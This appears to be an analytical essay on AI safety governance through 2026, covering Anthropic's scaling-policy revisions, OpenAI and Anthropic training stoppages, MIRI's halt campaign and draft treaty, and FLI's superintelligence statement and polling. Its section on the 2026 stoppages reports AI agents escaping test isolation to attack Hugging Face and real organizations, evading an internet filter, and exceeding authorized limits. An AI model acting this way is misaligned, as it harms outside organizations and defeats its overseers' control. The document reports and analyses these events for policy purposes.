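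Lawmakers then borrowed from the policies. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes these policies as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. Anthropic wrote that governments were starting to require frontier developers to create and publish frameworks for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. This supports Hubinger's prediction that voluntary policies would lead to binding ones. But Hubinger cared most about an RSP's requirement to stop, and in February 2026 Karnofsky saw no sign that regulators were close to requiring pauses or specific, ambitious protections.

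### The first use of ASL-3

Anthropic updated its policy in October 2024 and March 2025, before any model had required its stricter protections. In May 2025, it could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 could seriously help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. Anthropic had not shown that the model was dangerous, but it activated its ASL-3 protections as a precaution and released the model. The policy did not require a pause because Anthropic considered the protections ready.

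The policy seems to have led to real safety work. Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic in January 2025, described this work in detail in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Anthropic built classifiers that screen a model's inputs and outputs to stop users from tricking it into helping with weapons. Many teams had to connect the classifiers to the company's products, keep them fast, deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked, and make sure partners selling the model ran them too. He thought some teams would have given this work low priority without a public commitment. He is not impartial, but he also questioned whether this goal had deserved so much effort.

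Karnofsky's account of security is less favorable. The policy pushed Anthropic to protect its models' weights, and he worried that the company had neglected many smaller improvements as a result. Employees also disagreed about what the ASL-3 standard required. Some thought it meant stopping technically skilled employees from stealing weights they were authorized to use, which Karnofsky considered unrealistic in the time available. On 14 May, about a week before activating the protections, Anthropic changed the policy so that the standard no longer covered theft by employees who already had access to systems that process the weights. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, objected that a company should not weaken a requirement at the last minute in order to meet it.

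Critics also complained that Anthropic was weakening its promises more generally, including in the Effective Altruism Forum post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* (2025). Hubinger rejected the charge that Anthropic had not defined the next level, ASL-4. He wrote that the policy then in force clearly specified two thresholds, one for weapons and one for AI research, and that Anthropic had tested Claude Opus 4 against both before release. He was right that thresholds existed, but Anthropic had said much less about the protections a model would need after passing them.

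### Version 3.0

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0 and dropped the commitment that Hubinger had called very clear.

| | Version 1.0, September 2023 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| If protections fall short | Pause scaling or delay deployment | No general commitment to pause; the company reports the gap and its reasons |
| Protections for the most capable models | Requirements for Anthropic, many of them to be defined later | Recommendations for the whole industry |
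| Anthropic's own targets | The protections for the next safety level | Public goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which it may change |
| Reporting | Test results and changes to the policy | Risk Reports every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances |

One reason Anthropic gave was that its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing was not strong evidence that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial had not settled the question, and more powerful models were available by the time such a study ended. Another reason was that the American government had turned toward competitiveness and economic growth. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would give it evidence to persuade others to act, but this had mostly not happened.

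The third reason was that a single company might be unable to meet the highest standards. Anthropic cited a report by the research organization RAND, which found that security good enough to stop the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that within two years the company would cross thresholds associated with that kind of security. He thought the old policy would then have required Anthropic to pause, possibly for several years, or to restrict its business in ways that had a similar effect.

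Karnofsky also said that because Anthropic would have to stop or slow down alone if it declared that a model had crossed one of these lines, there was "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that its models lacked the ability or that its protections were on track. He did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable decisions, but his account as a senior employee confirmed what critics had predicted about companies judging themselves. The critics wanted somebody else to make the judgment, whereas Karnofsky wanted to remove the penalty for reporting danger so that the company could do so honestly.

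Anthropic's ambiguous tests are also relevant to Campos's first objection. Under ordinary risk management, a company that can't tell whether a risk is acceptable has to treat it as unacceptable. Anthropic did something similar in May 2025, when the precaution was manageable. But it gave up its commitment to do the same at higher levels, where the precaution could have meant stopping.

Anthropic adopted one of Campos's proposals. He had asked companies to separate what they would do alone, in a race, from what they thought would be enough, and to say openly that the first might not be enough. Version 3.0 makes this separation. Campos had also suggested that a company promise to follow the stricter measures if every other large laboratory did the same under reliable enforcement. Karnofsky was wary of tying Anthropic's conduct to its competitors' conduct. He wrote that Anthropic could not easily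 know how well competitors protected their models, so such a promise might commit it to something costly that nobody thought was a good idea.

### Reactions to the new policy

Karnofsky took significant responsibility for the change, which he had been pushing for since February 2025. He said the main goals of RSPs were to make companies work urgently on protections, to try out practices that could become law, and to build agreement about the risks. Getting companies to pause voluntarily, he said, had never been one of them. He argued that the clause Campos had attacked proved a company had always been allowed to continue. But he conceded that Anthropic's policy was easy to read as a promise to pause alone, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. He also thought he and METR had expected too much from capability tests and had overestimated how willing policymakers would be to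 treat AI as dangerous until someone proved it safe.

The clause also required a company that used it to declare that its own scaling was no longer safe. Karnofsky now thought this language too strong and doubted that such a declaration would alarm anyone, because a company would probably suspect its models were dangerous long before it could convince others. Under version 3.0, Anthropic can continue without one, though in its Risk Report it must compare its protections with competitors' and explain what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

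Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models," according to Futurism. Karnofsky expected a pause to make Anthropic look deluded and to help its competitors hire staff and raise money. He could imagine circumstances in which stopping unilaterally would be right, but did not think he could define them well enough in advance to promise to stop.

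Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, remembered the promise differently. He commented on Karnofsky's LessWrong post that almost every Anthropic employee he had spoken to had described the RSP as an explicit commitment and told him to hold the company to it. He gave the 2023 exchange between Hubinger and Wasil as an example. Habryka thought Karnofsky himself had been consistent, but another commenter disagreed, citing *We're Not Ready* and Karnofsky's 2024 report on if-then commitments.

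Both sides have a point. Karnofsky wrote in 2023 that if political support for regulation was weak, it would be "a major benefit for industry standards to include conditional pauses". Support did turn out to be weak, and he then helped remove the conditional pause from the leading example of such standards. But he had been writing about industry-wide standards and had not promised that one company would stop while the others carried on.

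In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz treated the change as a matter of trust and asked how far Anthropic had broken its promises. He pointed out that Karnofsky, who now called the old commitments a mistake, had not worked at Anthropic when it made them. Another reader had expected the weaker commitments and was more troubled by Karnofsky's attitude to government regulation, which they thought shirked responsibility.

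Yudkowsky said he would probably have felt betrayed if he had ever had "the faintest, tiniest credence" in the policy. Readers of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on LessWrong then argued about whether he had dismissed it from the start. One warned that people often misremember their past doubts and that friends may report those doubts selectively. Campos had put his predictions in writing, so they are better evidence of what critics expected.

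Anthropic had also signed the Seoul commitment not to develop a model if it could not keep the model's risks below its thresholds. Version 3.0 is hard to reconcile with that commitment. By 8 July 2026, Anthropic had revised the policy four more times, reaching version 3.4.

### The stoppages of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR's investigation found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had taken part in the attack. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured tests dating back to April.

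Both companies then stopped some of their work, much of it reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. OpenAI described its August decisions in *Path to Astra* (2026), whose title refers to its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The rest of this account comes from reports by Reuters, Axios, the Associated Press and the Press Trust of India.

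| Company and time | What stopped | How long | What prompted it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 7 August | Internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls | No length reported | OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached its "Critical" threshold for hacking ability | Reuters |
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release; its largest planned run also stayed on hold | Two weeks; the large run until 28 August | The attack on Hugging Face | Axios; OpenAI |
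| Anthropic, August | Outside tests of hacking ability, and the higher-risk environments used in reinforcement learning | Several weeks for the environments | Probably the breaches disclosed on 30 July | Anthropic |
| OpenAI, September | One training run, then all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | Until OpenAI is confident in additional safeguards | An agent got past an internet filter on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot | Press Trust of India |
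| OpenAI, reported on 28 September | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No new date reported | In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorized limits | Reuters |

The Associated Press instead linked the September pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI set a condition for resuming but gave no date, and had not announced a restart by 7 October 2026.

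A written threshold clearly influenced only the decision of 7 August, which came only after the attack on Hugging Face. On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level, and two days later it began releasing the model, reserving its full hacking abilities for a small group of testers. Crossing the threshold led to tighter controls and a restricted release. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it acted on test results before the public had the model, which resembles what supporters of RSPs had in mind, but Reuters did not report that the model had crossed a published limit.

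The other stoppages followed failures. METR had designed RSPs to catch a dangerous ability before anyone could misuse it, but OpenAI interrupted its training only after a real attack on Hugging Face. Campos's comparison with aviation, where standards rose after successive crashes, fits these months better than METR's design does.

### Which predictions of 2023 held

Supporters were right that other companies would adopt similar policies and that lawmakers would use them. They were also right that a public commitment could push a company to build protections it might otherwise have neglected, at least when the goal was achievable. Christiano's forecast that the ASL-3 trigger would come before any irreversible catastrophe has held.

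They were wrong about how clear the evidence would be. Karnofsky now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single threshold that companies would cross while there was still time to prevent serious danger, but with enough evidence to persuade governments. Anthropic spent months unable to say whether it had crossed such a threshold in biology. The evidence on hacking was much clearer, but partly because models had already broken into real organizations.

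Hubinger had observed that companies would give up possible future profits more readily than current ones, so it was easy to get them to agree to strict rules for later models. Those rules became hard to keep once the future profits became current. Anthropic removed its commitment when its leaders thought the most demanding thresholds might be less than two years away.

Campos and the other critics were right that competition would defeat a company's promise to stop alone, though Anthropic openly rewrote its policy and explained why, rather than using the white knight clause they had worried about. The idea that companies would never stop held up less well, since OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped in 2026 while each had strong competitors. However, two of those stoppages lasted only weeks, and Karnofsky had predicted in February that no frontier company would pause for long because of this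 kind of policy. OpenAI's September pause could still last longer than he predicted, but the cause was an escaped agent rather than a limit set in advance.

It is harder to judge whether RSPs weakened support for stronger laws, as some critics feared. Governments have mostly required companies to publish their safety policies, which is roughly what people worried about regulatory capture would have predicted. But Anthropic blamed the lack of stronger laws on a general turn toward competitiveness in American politics, and nobody knows whether Congress would have passed stricter rules without RSPs.

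Leahy and Alfour's main prediction also remains untested. They believed that if Open Philanthropy, ARC and safety staff at the laboratories all said publicly that progress should stop, this coordination would delay dangerous AI longer than any scaling policy could. Christiano and Karnofsky each published a qualified version of that view within days, but their organizations never issued a joint statement.

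## Why MIRI turned to campaigning for an international halt

MIRI, one of the oldest AI safety organizations, said publicly that progress toward AGI should stop. In 2024 it published three documents explaining why, after spending most of its history on research, it would now put campaigning first.

### The argument for campaigning before research

MIRI lost faith in alignment research some years before it began its campaign. In its December 2024 update, MIRI wrote that it had started cutting back its research program in late 2020 and 2021 and had turned to public awareness and governance in 2023. Until then, it had seen more hope in a technical solution, despite the lack of progress, because it thought an international agreement would be so difficult to reach.

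In the strategy update of January 2024, MIRI argued roughly as follows:

- AI smarter than humans may be only a few years away. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in the fall of 2023, their median forecast for AGI was nine years.
- Alignment research is very unlikely to succeed in time, and without it such AI will probably kill everyone.
- Governments could prevent this by jointly halting progress toward such systems.
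- In 2023 the public and policymakers became more willing to listen to this argument.
- An agreement is still unlikely, but every other known plan is even less likely to work.

MIRI concluded that policy should be its first priority, followed by communications to support it, and then research. It thought people had become more receptive, noting that Yudkowsky's TIME article had been the magazine's most visited page for a week. It also described a US Senate forum that Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened by asking guests how likely they thought doomsday was. The forum showed that politicians would discuss extinction in 2023, but not that they would restrict an industry to prevent it.

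MIRI could choose a plan it expected to fail because it thought alignment research was even less likely to succeed. In *MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us*, Seth Herd, an alignment researcher, wrote that the strategy seemed absurd on the surface, since MIRI thought doom was about 99 percent likely and knew that trying to stop AGI research probably wouldn't work. He found it less baffling after studying MIRI's arguments about risk. Someone who gives alignment research a 30 percent chance of success would have much less reason to switch to campaigning.

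In a footnote to the same update, Lisa Thiergart, who worked at MIRI, disagreed with the choice. She thought MIRI was best at research and wanted more of that research to support regulation, for example by working out how safety standards could use measurements. She expected more from persuading scientific advisers and decision-makers at the laboratories than from hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years. MIRI partly followed her advice. By November 2024, she and a colleague, Aaron Scher, had written a report for its new governance team on how countries could verify agreements about AI.

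### What MIRI wants to halt

MIRI has described the halt in several ways, and its descriptions became more precise over time.

| Date | What would stop | Who would stop it | Until when |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Progress toward smarter-than-human AI | The major governments, by international agreement | Until people understand such systems far better and can keep them from malicious or careless users |
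| May 2024 | Development of frontier AI systems worldwide | The major powers | Until people know how to build smarter-than-human systems safely |
| December 2024 | Frontier AI research | Governments, acting internationally | No condition given |
| November 2025 | Training above a fixed amount of compute, and research that leads toward superintelligence | A coalition led by the United States and China | Until alignment research has succeeded for years and other conditions hold, possibly decades |

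MIRI wanted the halt to end eventually, and wrote that never building smarter-than-human AI would be a tragedy. Its two best-known members, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, had an unusual idea of how the halt should end. They thought people should not attempt alignment at their current level of intelligence. They wanted to enhance human intelligence first, perhaps by running a copy of a human brain on a computer, and leave the problem to the smarter people who resulted.

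Yudkowsky had become more pessimistic since his TIME article, in which he guessed that safe superhuman AI might take about 30 years. A commenter on MIRI's update quoted him as no longer believing that the present civilization would solve alignment with 30 to 50 years of hard work. Other readers thought that seriously enhancing human intelligence would take decades or generations, though some disputed this. A halt that depends on such enhancement could therefore last much longer than most supporters of a pause have in mind.

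MIRI still asked for an "off-switch" as a smaller, interim step. In its May 2024 communications strategy, it asked laboratories as well as governments to develop one, and specified international controls on compute and quick procedures for using them. Someone who doubts that a halt is necessary could still want governments to be prepared to impose one.

### Why MIRI refuses to ask for less

MIRI expected ordinary politics to turn any strong proposal into an ineffective compromise. It thought governments would pass and enforce strong enough laws only if policymakers understood that misaligned superhuman AI would kill everyone, "including their children". In MIRI's view, a milder message might make policymakers more willing to meet with it but would not give them a reason to take such drastic action.

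Several people had advised MIRI's communications manager to be more diplomatic. She answered that many other organizations already were, and that many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private but published "the watered-down version". Her complaint is close to Leahy and Alfour's, though she did not accuse anyone of lying. MIRI also wrote that it wanted to shatter the Overton window, not shift it.

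Soares signed the 2023 pause letter as a first step, although its demands were much smaller than MIRI's are now. MIRI's later strategy still allows signing on those terms, since the off-switch is also a smaller step, but it rules out presenting a smaller step as sufficient or hiding the larger demand to win support. By insisting on this, MIRI gives up the broad coalition that made the letter famous.

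### New leaders, a governance team and a book

In October 2023 MIRI announced that Malo Bourgon would become its chief executive. Soares is now its president. MIRI also hired a communications team, which had about seven full-time members by late 2025, including Soares and Yudkowsky. MIRI chose not to organize protests or build demonstrations of frightening AI, because other groups were doing both.

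MIRI also created a technical governance team to work out how a halt could function. The team's research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), appeared in May 2025 and called a halt the most credible way to avoid human extinction. It posed practical questions, such as which chips governments would have to monitor after a halt began and what they could control besides compute.

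The campaign has cost little compared with what the AI industry spends. MIRI spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023, expected to spend $5.6 million in 2024, and spent about $7.1 million in 2025. Its reserves fell from about $16 million at the end of 2024 to an expected $10 million a year later. In late 2025 it held its first fundraiser in six years, seeking $6 million, and planned to spend around $8 million in 2026. A year earlier, MIRI had warned donors that it did not know how many of those who had funded its research would also fund a campaign.

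The campaign's best-known product is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky and Soares published in September 2025. They argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, and with today's understanding of AI, everyone on Earth will die. The book became a *New York Times* bestseller. Its endorsers included Yoshua Bengio, the economist Ben Bernanke and several former national security officials, an audience MIRI had particularly wanted to reach. MIRI had also wanted to depend less on Yudkowsky as its public face, but a bestseller under his name probably increased that dependence.

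### The draft agreement

In November 2025 the governance team published a full draft of an international agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The team presented the draft as one way to carry out the prohibition that the Future of Life Institute had called for a month earlier, and described the numbers in it as best guesses.

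Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition open to all countries and would be the first members of its executive council. A technical body would run inspections and could adjust the limits, subject to a veto by either country. Scher and colleagues thought the agreement needed both countries. They estimated that a pause by the United States alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without worldwide enforcement might last a couple of years.

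The limits apply to the total compute in a training run. The last column shows how long a run at each limit would take on 16 Nvidia H100 chips working at half their maximum speed. Together, the 16 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025.

| Compute in one run | Rule | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed | Up to 7 days |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed only with advance approval and monitoring, using methods on an approved list | 7 days to 2 years |
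| Above 10²³ FLOP, for further training of an existing model | Banned | More than 73 days |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | More than 2 years |

These limits are strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times the maximum. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to give written approval for every run in the monitored range, so a European university that wanted to train a modest language model for two weeks could need permission from both countries. The technical body could make exceptions for medical technology, self-driving cars and other narrow uses, and people could keep using existing models.

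Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit models' capabilities, but said nobody could reliably predict those before training. They therefore chose an imperfect measure that inspectors can check in advance, whereas responsible scaling policies tie restrictions to capabilities.

#### Verification

Every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility where inspectors could monitor it. Governments would have 120 days to find these chips and register them. Scher and colleagues thought that intelligence agencies could probably locate data centers with about 10,000 chips, but that clusters of fewer than 100 might be quite hard to find.

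The 16-chip limit works well against training new models, because two years is a long time to run an illegal project, but less well against further training of existing ones. By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the 10²⁴ limit, and had released the weights of many of them for anyone to download. A group could legally keep 16 chips without monitoring and use them to pass the 10²³ limit on further training of one of these models in about ten and a half weeks. Scher and colleagues accepted that the limit might need to fall to eight chips, which would double that time.

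Verification would depend more on the United States and China watching each other than on the coalition's inspectors. Any member could request a surprise inspection, and the inspected country would have 24 hours to admit the team. But the executive council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so as long as the United States and China were the council's only members, either could block an inspection on its own territory. Both would therefore keep running their own intelligence operations, and the technical body would give them everything it learned. Members would also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

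#### Restrictions on research

The draft bans research as well as training. According to an estimate cited by Scher and colleagues, better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after a little more than five years, someone could train a model to match DeepSeek-V3 with 10²² FLOP, which would take a week on 16 H100s and require no approval. A limit on compute alone would soon stop working, or would have to fall until it covered ordinary computers.

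Members would have to prohibit work on more efficient training, better AI chips and anything else that made the agreement harder to verify. To check compliance, officials could interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organizations. Scher and colleagues thought this was feasible because the leading AI companies employed only about 5,000 technical staff. They conceded that a few people developing a different kind of AI on common hardware might escape notice. They also said that restricting research was normally a bad idea and that they were not excited about these restrictions.

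Scher and colleagues also admitted that governments could abuse the proposed powers, which was part of why Nora Belrose had objected to a global pause in 2023. They answered that without an agreement, perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence, which would be a worse threat to freedom. That is a fair answer to someone who expects people to control such a system, but it does less to justify MIRI's position, because MIRI's members think that almost certainly nobody would control the first superintelligence.

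#### Enforcement

The draft adds enforcement details that the TIME article lacked, and some of them make the proposal more dangerous. Any single member could take "protective actions" against a country inside or outside the agreement if that member had credible evidence of work toward superintelligence. These actions include launching cyberattacks, seizing chips and destroying hardware by military force.

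Except in emergencies, a member would first have to try other measures, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It would also have to publish its reasons and the conditions under which it would stop. It could not use the threat as a pretext to take territory or change a government. Other members would promise not to retaliate against an action that met these requirements.

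The executive council would review each action, but mostly after the fact and by consensus, so if the United States attacked a Chinese data center, it could block a finding that the attack was unjustified. The draft also cites the right of self-defense in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies where "an armed attack occurs". Treating the construction of a computer system as grounds for self-defense would be a very broad reading of that right, and a country outside the agreement would have no reason to accept it.

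#### How the halt would end

Scher and colleagues suggested that governments might lift the restrictions after alignment researchers had been solving problems for years and experts agreed that the researchers' methods would work on superintelligence. They also wanted strong protection against misuse, and for development to resume in a single, internationally monitored project. Governments could add conditions about unemployment or concentrated power.

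They left the details open, and nobody would be obliged to lift the ban at any point. That supports Matthew Barnett's worry in 2023 that a pause might never end. In reply to a similar objection, Scher and colleagues wrote that nobody knows how hard alignment is, so governments should prepare for a long halt and could shorten it if the problem proved easier. They thought even a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially.

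### Is MIRI too sure that alignment is hard?

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has long written about AI risk on LessWrong, also favored a pause but criticized MIRI's new strategy. He recalled arguing with MIRI in 2011 that it was too confident it could quickly build AI and align it. He now thought it was probably too confident that alignment could not be solved. He estimated about a 50 percent chance of losing most of the future's value because alignment failed, and about a 50 percent chance of losing it even if alignment succeeded. The combined chance of about 75 percent was, in his view, more than enough to justify a pause.

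He worried that MIRI's certainty could hurt everyone who wanted a halt. If alignment seemed to make progress in the next few years, the public might conclude that MIRI had been wrong and stop listening to other warnings about AI. He suggested also giving other reasons for a halt, such as that people are not ready to use godlike powers wisely.

A reply on MIRI's behalf accepted part of this. It said that MIRI should lose credibility if its predictions failed, and that the writer would be much less enthusiastic about government intervention without the premise about alignment. But the writer did not want to emphasize the danger of bad people controlling AI, because governments might respond by racing to get it first.

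Two years later, Scher and colleagues had moved closer to Wei Dai's position. They based their argument on a 10 percent chance of extinction, a figure many experts accept, and added that a halt would also help with unemployment, misuse and concentrated power. This makes the case easier to accept, but someone who starts from 10 percent has to weigh decades of lost benefits against the risk more carefully than someone nearly certain of extinction.

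On LessWrong, a reader of *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* questioned MIRI's record. The reader wrote that Yudkowsky had expected a small group to write an AI that improved itself, had dismissed the neural networks that today's systems use, and had underestimated how much compute mattered. The reader added that language models had turned out surprisingly willing to do what people ask, unlike the genies in MIRI's old thought experiments.

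Clara Collier made a similar point about the book in the magazine *Asterisk*. She wrote that AI had changed completely since 2008 while MIRI's conclusions had stayed the same. She also thought the change might weaken the argument, because the most capable models learn from human writing and may absorb human values from it.

A MIRI employee replied to such critics that the argument had never depended on how the AI was built. In the employee's view, any system powerful enough to end wars or extend human life would be very hard to make safe, and harder still if developers train it without understanding how it works. The employee also saw deception and hacking by current models as confirming MIRI's predictions. But if bad behavior by current models supports the theory, good behavior should count against it to some degree.

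Another critic accepted that superintelligence would be hard to make safe but disputed the book's further claim that an unsafe AI would kill everyone, because it might bargain with people or remain a tool without goals of its own. One blogger thought MIRI overestimated how hard it would be to align an AI adequately, and called a halt expensive and risky. He still wanted preparations in case a halt became necessary, which is close to what MIRI means by an off-switch.

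### Can a research institute do policy?

MIRI had hired people for their ability in mathematics and AI, and some supporters of the change wondered whether its staff could also influence governments. One critic on the Effective Altruism Forum predicted that MIRI would achieve little in politics and would discourage people from doing technical research. MIRI conceded that it was new to this work and was probably making mistakes. American tax law also limited how much it could lobby as a charity, so it planned to work with organizations that had more freedom.

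MIRI has since gained access to policymakers. Its researchers took part in the working groups that drafted a code of practice under the EU's AI Act. In late 2025 Bourgon testified before a committee of the Canadian House of Commons, and Scher spoke to scientific advisers of the UN secretary-general about verification. MIRI also reported that members of Congress had found the book valuable. These signs of influence on individuals come mostly from MIRI's own account, and no government has adopted a halt.

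The premise about governments has held up worst so far. In January 2024 MIRI saw "a glimmer of hope" in policymakers' new interest. In November 2025 Scher and colleagues wrote that neither the United States nor China was concerned enough to agree to a halt, so they proposed starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding restrictions as support grew. The governance team planned to prepare smaller legislative proposals in 2026 that politicians could use immediately. MIRI had not lowered its final demand, but in practice it had moved closer to the step-by-step politics it criticized in 2024.

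### MIRI's halt and the slowdowns of 2026

In July 2026, employees of AI companies published a letter asking for something similar to MIRI's off-switch. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic that summer were much further from what MIRI wants, because each company acted alone and decided for itself when to resume. Yudkowsky continued to argue in 2026 for a treaty covering everyone.

The attack on Hugging Face also exposed a limit of the draft agreement, which mainly restricts training. The harm came from running models that already existed. Scher and colleagues had warned that once someone trained a model that could cause a catastrophe just by running, governments would also need more invasive measures to control its use. The attack was not a catastrophe on that scale, but it suggests how waiting could make their agreement harder to enforce. A ban on larger training runs would prevent more capable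 successors but leave the existing models, and any stolen copies, in operation.

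## The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence and its signers compared with 2023

On 22 October 2025, a month before MIRI published its draft agreement, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) released the Statement on Superintelligence, a 30-word sentence. FLI called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until it has "strong public buy-in" and scientists broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably".

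FLI wrote that it wanted to create common knowledge of how many experts and public figures opposed a rush to superintelligence, so that each of them would know the others agreed. The Center for AI Safety had given almost the same reason for its 2023 extinction statement. FLI seems to have borrowed the format too, publishing a long list of names under a short text.

### What would count as consensus and buy-in

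FLI did not say which scientists have to agree, how many, or who would ask them. AI researchers as a whole might answer differently from safety specialists. The people who know a frontier model best also tend to work for its developer, which wants to build the next one.

The Daily Beast quoted the condition as a consensus that superintelligence "can be developed safely and controllably", but FLI wrote "will be done". FLI's wording depends on how developers will behave as well as on what researchers know. A scientist who believes that a safe method exists, but expects a company in a hurry to skip it, could accept The Daily Beast's version and still reject FLI's.

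Signers also differed on the standard of safety they had in mind. In the Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s launch announcement, Yoshua Bengio wanted scientists to work out how to design systems "fundamentally incapable of harming people". The actor Stephen Fry thought people could by definition neither understand nor control superintelligence, in which case scientists could never truthfully agree that it was safe. Stuart Russell wrote that the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Max Tegmark, FLI's president, said in the same announcement that experts wanted to ban superintelligence. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, doubted that anyone could ever prove superintelligence safe and would accept a very low but nonzero risk.

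Buy-in is even less definite. FLI did not say whether it meant the American public, the public of every country, or their elected representatives. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a poll report that FLI released with the statement, comes closest to a definition. The pollsters counted people as "bought in" to superhuman AI if they wanted companies to develop it through normal business processes or as quickly as possible, and 16 percent did. Another 64 percent were "not bought in", made up of 30 percent who thought nobody should ever develop it and, by subtraction, about 34 percent who wanted its safety confirmed first. The pollsters called a further 16 percent "ambiguous".

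Scientific consensus that superintelligence would be safe could affect public buy-in, because it would give the 34 percent what they had asked for. Together with the people already bought in, they would make up about half the public, or about two-thirds if the ambiguous group joined them. FLI did not say whether either share would count as "strong" buy-in.

FLI also did not name anyone to judge whether the conditions hold. When the pollsters asked who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI, respondents ranked international scientific organizations, national regulators and independent scientific organizations highest, with technology companies fourth.

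### What the poll found

Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025. It weighted the sample to represent the country and reported a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. It described superhuman AI to respondents as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". It also told them that many researchers thought expert-level AI could lead to superhuman AI within months or even weeks, and that advocates promised enormous benefits while critics warned of extreme risks. The poll therefore measured opinion after a short briefing, which may differ from opinion before it.

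The Future of Life Institute published its own account of the results in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). The 64 percent figure appears there for two separate questions.

| What the pollsters asked about | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| How superhuman AI should be developed | Never, or only once it is proven safe and controllable | 64% |
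| | Never (part of the 64%) | 30% |
| | Through normal business processes, or as quickly as possible | 16% |
| | As quickly as possible (part of the 16%) | 5% |
| How expert-level AI should be developed | Never, or only once it is proven safe and controllable | 57% |
| An "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe | Support | 64% |
| "Slow, heavily regulated" development | Support | 73% |

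FLI's summary gives the answer about superhuman AI correctly, but its launch announcement left out the people who answered "never" and described all 64 percent as wanting scientific agreement on safety first. The news aggregator Particle News did much the same. Mowshowitz interpreted the 64 percent as agreement with the statement itself, and Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI*, also reported that the public "generally agreed with the statement".

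The poll answers, as Bryson Gillette described them, did not mention a legal prohibition or public buy-in, so the poll did not test support for FLI's text. But someone who thinks nobody should ever build superhuman AI would probably accept a ban on it, so 64 percent is a reasonable rough measure of sympathy for the prohibition.

FLI used the 5 percent more loosely. Tegmark said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", and FLI described the remaining 5 percent as the only supporters of the status quo. But about 11 percent of respondents chose development through normal business processes, which describes what AI companies were doing in 2025 at least as well. If they are counted, 16 percent supported the status quo, still a small minority.

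Support for an immediate pause is harder to interpret because respondents could approve of several approaches at once. Regulating AI like software was among the three most popular approaches, ahead of the pause, so at least 64 percent must have supported it and at least 28 percent must have supported both. Many people seem to have endorsed caution in general without preferring a pause over ordinary regulation.

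A later poll by the AI Policy Institute (2026) compared competing approaches more directly. Of 1,007 likely voters surveyed on 10 and 11 June 2026, a majority supported measures for deploying AI safely rather than an outright ban or no regulation. This is consistent with FLI's result, which concerned a ban that would end when AI is safe, but it suggests that fewer people favor a halt when they are also offered an option between a ban and no regulation.

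Bryson Gillette also found that people who knew more about AI were more cautious. Among those who scored highest on a test of what AI could already do, 72 percent did not support superhuman AI, compared with 49 percent of the lowest scorers. However, the test gave credit for knowing that AI can deceive people and act to avoid being shut down, and people who worry about AI may be more likely to have read about those behaviors. Among respondents who worked in AI, 52 percent supported unrestricted development.

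### How FLI's request changed after 2023

In the 2023 pause letter, FLI asked for something a few laboratories could have done immediately. The prohibition proposed in 2025 covers a kind of AI that did not exist, so a company could continue all its current projects and say that none of them would produce superintelligence.

FLI's definition leaves room for that argument because FLI set the threshold at "essentially all" cognitive tasks in the statement's introduction but at "most cognitive tasks" in the launch announcement. An AI system could reach the lower threshold much earlier.

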